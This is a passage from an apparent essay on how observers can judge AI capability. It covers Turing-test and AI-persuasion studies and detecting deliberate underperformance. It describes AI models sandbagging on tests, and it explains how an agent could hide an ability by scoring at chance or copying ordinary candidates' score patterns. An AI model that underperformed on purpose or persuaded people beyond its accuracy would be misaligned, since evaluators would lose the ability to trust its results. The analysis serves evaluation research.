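
Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a program is rather than how intelligent. The judges were not trying to decide which partner was more capable, so their mistakes do not show that they would have misjudged capability. The results do show that in five minutes of casual conversation, a capable agent can pass for an ordinary person, as Cicero did in Diplomacy.

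*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finnish, a language the researchers expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times. The model met the criterion for passing that the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two thirds of the time when they reach a verdict, so a larger experiment might have shown that people can often tell the human from the model.

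### Persuasive and correct

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can record people's opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, then rated it again.

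Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying how the AI argued and practising against it, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, fundraisers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

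The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like superhuman speed than superhuman quality.

An agent that persuades people by text better than champion debaters do hasn't shown that it knows more than they do. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Listeners were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying or making things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners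 feeling that they had learnt a lot.

A persuasive agent may not be especially capable either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the amount of factual material in a model's replies affected persuasion more than the model's size did.

Other researchers have asked people directly whether an AI's answers are correct. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models that had been further trained to give answers people approve of. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people checking their work in a limited time accepted wrong answers more often.

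An observer should be wary of judging an agent by how well it explains itself. If the agent is better at persuasion than at the subject, its explanations may make the observer's judgement worse.

### What helps people judge better

Teaching people some of the skill they are judging can help them judge it much better. In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems, then gave half of them about ten minutes' training in how to solve such problems. Afterwards the students said which of their own answers were right. Among those who had scored in the bottom quarter, the trained students correctly judged about 9.3 of their ten answers and the untrained students about 3.5. Tossing a coin would have given 5. These trained students also lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to the truth.

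Kruger and Dunning note the paradox that training made people aware of their incompetence by making them competent. No training will make an observer as competent as a superintelligence. But an observer may learn to check answers in a field where they could never find them, as with the factors of a large number.

Comparing two agents can also help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers, and a program confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without help. They could rely on the genuine quotations without trusting either model. Comparison is less useful when both agents are trying to create the same impression. In Jones and Bergen's games, where a person and a model both tried to seem human, judges picked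 GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. Judges did best when they said something strange or told their partner to ignore its instructions. Experience with chatbots made no consistent difference.

Steyvers and colleagues changed a model's explanations to reflect how confident it was in each answer, which made people better at telling which answers were likely to be right. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and the model does not misreport that confidence.

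Records help because chance errors average out. Suppose an impression from one short film correlates at 0.3 with intelligence, and the errors in different impressions are independent. The average of ten impressions would correlate at about 0.7, and an observer using it would pick the more intelligent of two people about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single impression. The gain will be smaller if the same thing, such as a confident voice, misleads the observer every time. A record of results, like the 15 maze races, avoids that problem.

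The evidence that time alone helps is weaker. Cognitive reflection is associated with how people judge the maze searches, but that does not show that making people wait would change their judgements. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People may have reconsidered, or they may have forgotten true and false claims alike.

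An answer key helps most, because marking with one takes hardly any judgement. Even the weakest students in the grammar experiment could have marked every test accurately with a key. But the observer also needs time to use it. The AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, so a listener would have had about 23 seconds to look up each one.

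## Why poor performance proves less than good performance

A machine that did every sum instantly and correctly would soon fail the Turing test, because no person can do that. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that the machine could make mistakes on purpose. His sample conversation may contain such a mistake. The judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds the witness answers 105,621. The correct total is 105,721. Turing does not say whether the witness is a person or a machine.

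Faking good performance is much harder than faking poor performance. Turing wrote that a man who tried to pass as a machine "would clearly make a very poor showing", because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away.

In many tests of ability, passing shows that the agent has the ability, but failing does not show that it lacks it, because an able agent can fail on purpose. Suppose an observer asks an agent to factor the product of two large secret primes, and thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance it can. If the agent succeeds, it is practically certain to have the ability. If it fails, the conclusion depends on how likely an able agent would be to hide the skill. If that chance is 10%, Bayes's rule gives a 9% probability that the agent is able, and if it is 50%, the probability is 33%. Further failures of the same kind don't lower these figures, because an agent that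 is determined to hide a skill will fail every time.

### Two theorems about what an agent can tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a preprint, gives a mathematical account of this asymmetry. He describes each party by the inputs it cannot tell apart. An input here is anything that someone might show the agent, such as a question or a picture. If two inputs look the same to an agent, it has to treat them in the same way. Agent B is at least as sharp as observer A if

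$$s \equiv_B s' \;\Rightarrow\; s \equiv_A s'$$

for every pair of inputs s and s′. The left side means that B cannot tell s from s′, and the right side means that A cannot either. So B never confuses two inputs that A can tell apart.

Mahran's example uses 20 solutions to maths problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed. The observer reads only the final answer, so for each answer the valid and the flawed solution look the same to them. In the test, the observer shows the agent a solution, and the agent has to send back one that looks the same to the observer. Four agents take the test:

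| What the agent can tell apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the final answer | Can pass on all 20 |
| Only the final answer | Can pass on all 20 |
| Only the final answer, and it mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on the 3s or the 8s |
| Both, but it mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on the 3s or the 8s |

The first agent is sharper than the observer, and the second is exactly as sharp as the observer. Both can pass by always returning a valid solution with the right final answer. Their replies are then identical, so the observer cannot tell that the first agent also follows the reasoning.

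Mahran's first theorem is that an agent sharper than the observer can always imitate the observer. It can work out which inputs look the same to the observer, then reply as if they looked the same to itself. It can use the same method to imitate any other agent that is no sharper than itself, including one that fails the test.

The second theorem covers agents that miss a distinction. The third agent can't tell 3 from 8, so it gives both the same reply, and no reply is right for both. An observer who tries both will see it get at least one wrong.

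Passing the test therefore sets a minimum on what the agent can tell apart, but no maximum. Mahran also proves that the observer can't do better with another test if they mark it using only what they can perceive.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. The fourth agent fails on the same solutions as the third, although it can follow reasoning that the observer cannot. The first agent could also fail on purpose. An observer who treated every failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly accuse the honest third and fourth agents, and would miss the first agent if it was pretending to be the observer's equal.

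Better observers can confirm more abilities, but they still can't tell whether an agent that fails is hiding an ability or lacks it. If we add a second observer who reads only the reasoning, the two together can tell all 20 solutions apart. The first agent, if willing, can now pass a harder test and show that it follows the reasoning. If it would rather hide this ability, it can keep sending back valid solutions and fail whenever the original was flawed, as the second agent does.

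Mahran concludes that observers can't infer from an AI system's behaviour alone that it lacks a dangerous ability unless they assume it is cooperating. Researchers have already observed AI models deliberately underperforming on tests.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the agent has no memory between questions and always gives the same reply to the same input. If the third agent instead chose at random between 3 and 8, its chance of passing on both would be at most one in four. If the observer tried each five times, the agent's chance of passing every time would be at most 1 in 1,024.

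The observer also has to try the right inputs. Suppose the third agent always sends back a 3 when it sees an 8. An observer who tries five of the ten final answers, chosen at random, will miss the 8 half the time. Real tests have far more possible inputs, and Mahran does not estimate how many an observer would need to try.

A more serious limitation is that an agent can tell inputs apart without being competent. A photocopier would pass the test with the 20 solutions. Competence does require telling inputs apart, because an agent that confuses two questions with different answers must get at least one wrong. But a language model that can repeat any question word for word counts as telling all questions apart. As Mahran acknowledges, its wrong answers then come from a lack of competence, which his second theorem does not cover. The theorem is therefore much less useful for testing language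 models than the worked example suggests.

A related weakness of the first theorem is that it proves suitable replies exist, but not that the agent can work them out. Taken literally, it implies that even a photocopier could imitate a highly intelligent agent if someone attached the right rule for choosing its replies.

Exact imitation can be hard even for an agent that is much more capable than its target, because it requires knowing which mistakes the target makes. The chess engine Stockfish can easily lose to a beginner on purpose, but it predicts human moves less accurately than Maia, a weaker program, so it would have trouble losing the way a particular beginner does.

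An agent that imitates a beginner poorly may still go undetected. Its mistakes would look unusual to an observer who expected an ordinary beginner, but some honest weak player might make the same ones. Mahran points out that behaviour can reveal concealment only to an observer who already has some idea of how honest agents behave.

### Confirming a difference the observer cannot see

An observer can confirm that an agent is sharper than they are, if the agent is willing to show it. The two-ball test does this, because the colour-blind observer keeps a private record of when they swapped the balls. Mahran's limit does not apply, since the observer marks the replies against that record as well as by what they can perceive. (The hidden rules in C-test ONE serve the same purpose.)

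The observer in Mahran's example could do something similar. A colleague gives them two solutions with the same final answer, one valid and one flawed, and writes which is which on the back. The observer shuffles the sheets, shows the agent the fronts and asks which solution is flawed. An agent that can't follow the reasoning will soon make a mistake. But an agent that wanted to hide its ability could guess, so this test is one-sided too.

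### Ranking agents by who can imitate whom

If one agent can imitate another perfectly, it may make sense to call the first at least as intelligent as the second. In the MIT blog post *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) proposes ranking all agents this way.

To compare agents A and B, a copy of B acts as the judge. It talks to a partner who is equally likely to be another copy of B or a copy of A with instructions to imitate B. At the end, the judge has to say which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if

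$$\Pr(\text{the judge is right}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small margin. A counts as strictly more intelligent than B if it meets this standard and B does not meet it when they exchange roles.

For example, suppose ε is 0.05. If copies of B identify their partner correctly 52% of the time and copies of A do so 90% of the time, A ranks above B. Mitropolsky reasons that A can then do everything B can, at least as far as B can judge, and can also do something B cannot.

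He also expects publicity to weaken this test less than most. When the questions in an ordinary test become public, AI models may learn the answers in training. If models learned about this test, they might get better at questioning and imitating each other, which would make the test harder to pass without real ability.

Like a rating scale, this ranking works only if the results are transitive, so that if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A can also imitate C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of agents, in a version of the experiment where the judge can consult another copy of itself. These agents sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and when they imitate someone themselves, they do it in the same way whatever came earlier in the conversation. The argument has three steps:

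1. B is the judge and asks its partner to imitate C. Since B can't tell A from another copy of B, A's imitation of C must look the same to B as B's own.
2. The two imitations must look the same to C as well. If they didn't, B could ask a copy of itself to imitate C and use that copy's reactions to tell them apart.
3. B's imitation is good enough to fool C, so A's must be too.

The proof does not track the margins. If each comparison allows a small error, the errors could add up over a long chain of agents, as they can on a ladder of Elo ratings.

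Two agents may also each fail to imitate the other, even if one is far cleverer. If one person speaks only Finnish and another speaks only Japanese, neither could pass as the other, whichever is cleverer. Mitropolsky describes agents that cannot imitate one another as equally intelligent, but this does not follow.

Imitation also requires knowledge of the target. With a margin of 0.05, GPT-4.5 would have counted as at least as intelligent as Jones and Bergen's judges only when it had a persona. Mitropolsky suggests that letting the imitator question a copy of its target beforehand might help.

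Ranking A strictly above B also depends on A doing its best as the judge. If A can imitate B but wants to seem no more capable than B, it could guess at random when it is the judge. It would then be right half the time, and the two agents would be ranked equal.

### Catching people who fail on purpose

People sometimes pretend to have a disability, for instance to get compensation or avoid punishment. Psychologists can catch some of them with a forced-choice test, which makes the person choose between two possible answers to each question.

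Someone who really can't tell which answer is right will be right about half the time by luck. On a test with 50 questions, the chance that such a person gets 15 or fewer right is

$$\frac{1}{2^{50}}\sum_{i=0}^{15}\binom{50}{i} \approx 0.0033$$

or about 0.3%. A score that low suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend this kind of calculation for hearing tests, and give the probabilities for tests with 2 to 100 trials and 2 to 10 possible answers. Audiologists had often used one fixed pass rate for chance, whatever the length of the test, although lucky streaks matter more in short tests.

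This method avoids the usual problem with failure because someone who didn't know the right answers couldn't reliably avoid them. Choosing the wrong answer 40 times out of 50 takes as much knowledge as choosing the right answer 40 times.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a man suspected of theft who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong ten times in a row. The result showed that the man could compare the values, but not how intelligent he was beyond that.

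A low score is weaker evidence of pretending when few people have a reason to pretend. For example, assume half of pretenders score 15 or less on the 50-question test, and everyone else guesses. If one person in ten is pretending, about 94% of people with such scores are pretenders. If only one in 1,000 is pretending, the figure is about 13%, and most of the low scores come from people with a real disability who guessed unluckily.

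The test also misses anyone who realises they should answer at random. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that a substantial proportion of pretenders do this. They asked 73 people to feign red-green colour blindness and examined whether a runs test could help catch those who answered at random. A runs test checks whether answers switch between right and wrong more or less often than chance would produce. Someone who mixes right and wrong answers on purpose may alternate too much, like a player trying to be unpredictable in matching pennies.

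A 50-question test is too short to show a mild tendency to alternate between right and wrong answers. Someone who alternated 60% of the time would switch about 29 times, only 1.4 standard deviations above the 24.5 expected from guessing. Someone who secretly tossed a coin to decide each answer would show no such tendency.

The same calculation applies to an AI system. If a model gets only 15 of 50 two-choice questions right, it probably has information about the answers, though a fault such as a reversed answer key could also explain the score. A capable agent that wanted to seem ignorant would aim for about 25, the score expected from guessing.

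Seeming mediocre is harder than seeming ignorant, because the agent has to choose which questions to get wrong. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and an ordinary candidate gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. An agent that could answer all 100 might match that total by getting 40 wrong at random. It would then get about 30 right in each half, and no ordinary candidate does that badly on the easy questions and that well on the hard ones.

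This check is less reliable for AI systems than for people, because an honest system with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence could also have an odd mixture of scores. An agent that knew how ordinary candidates did could copy their pattern of scores as well as their total.

### Whether a program could recognise superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general procedure can judge an agent's intelligence from its program alone. They mainly ask whether people could prevent a superintelligence from doing harm, but they add that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

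They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it was superintelligent.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, behaves exactly like some superintelligent program S.
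3. If T stops, the new program is superintelligent. If T runs forever, the new program never answers anything, so it is not.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, replies to a later version of the paper in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He points out that Rice's theorem applies only to traits that depend entirely on which output a program gives for each input. Other traits can be easy to decide. For example, anyone can count a program's internal states to check whether there are ten.

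Fox thinks superintelligence probably depends on speed as well as outputs. He doubts that people would call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. A superintelligence also has to beat people at tasks such as bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. Adding pointless steps to a program slows it down without changing its outputs. Two programs can therefore have the same outputs when only one is fast enough to be superintelligent, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

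Fox's point breaks the argument above. If T takes a thousand years to stop, the new program takes a thousand years to answer its first question. The program is then not superintelligent even though T stops, so we can no longer tell from the checker's verdict whether T stops.

This does not show that a checker could exist, and Fox leaves the question open. He proves that some traits that Rice's theorem does not cover are also undecidable.

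A small change to the argument avoids the problem of speed. The new program runs T for only as many steps as there are characters in the question. If T stops within that time, the program gives a useless answer, and otherwise it answers as S would. This adds only a tiny delay, so if T never stops, the new program is practically as good as S. If T stops after a million steps, the program fails on every question with at least a million characters. If a superintelligence has to answer questions of every length well, we could again tell from the checker's verdict whether T stops.

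If only questions up to a certain length matter and the agent has a fixed time to answer, a checker could in principle ask every possible question and compare the replies with a list of acceptable ones. This is impractical because there are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, and someone would have to write the list of acceptable replies.

Neither paper settles whether an observer can recognise a particular machine as superintelligent. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but Fox stresses that it does not rule out a verdict on an individual program. For example, an observer can tell without a general procedure that a program that prints "hello" and stops is not superintelligent.

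The busy beaver, one of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, illustrates the difference. It is the program that leaves the most marks on its tape among programs of its size that eventually stop. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the leading candidate with five internal states was known to stop after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 other programs ran forever. In 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs settled all the remaining cases and used a proof checker to confirm that the candidate was the busy beaver.

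A superintelligence's program would be far larger, and people might never manage a similar proof about it. For some programs, no such proof is possible from a given set of axioms, but neither paper shows that a superintelligence's program would have to be one of them.
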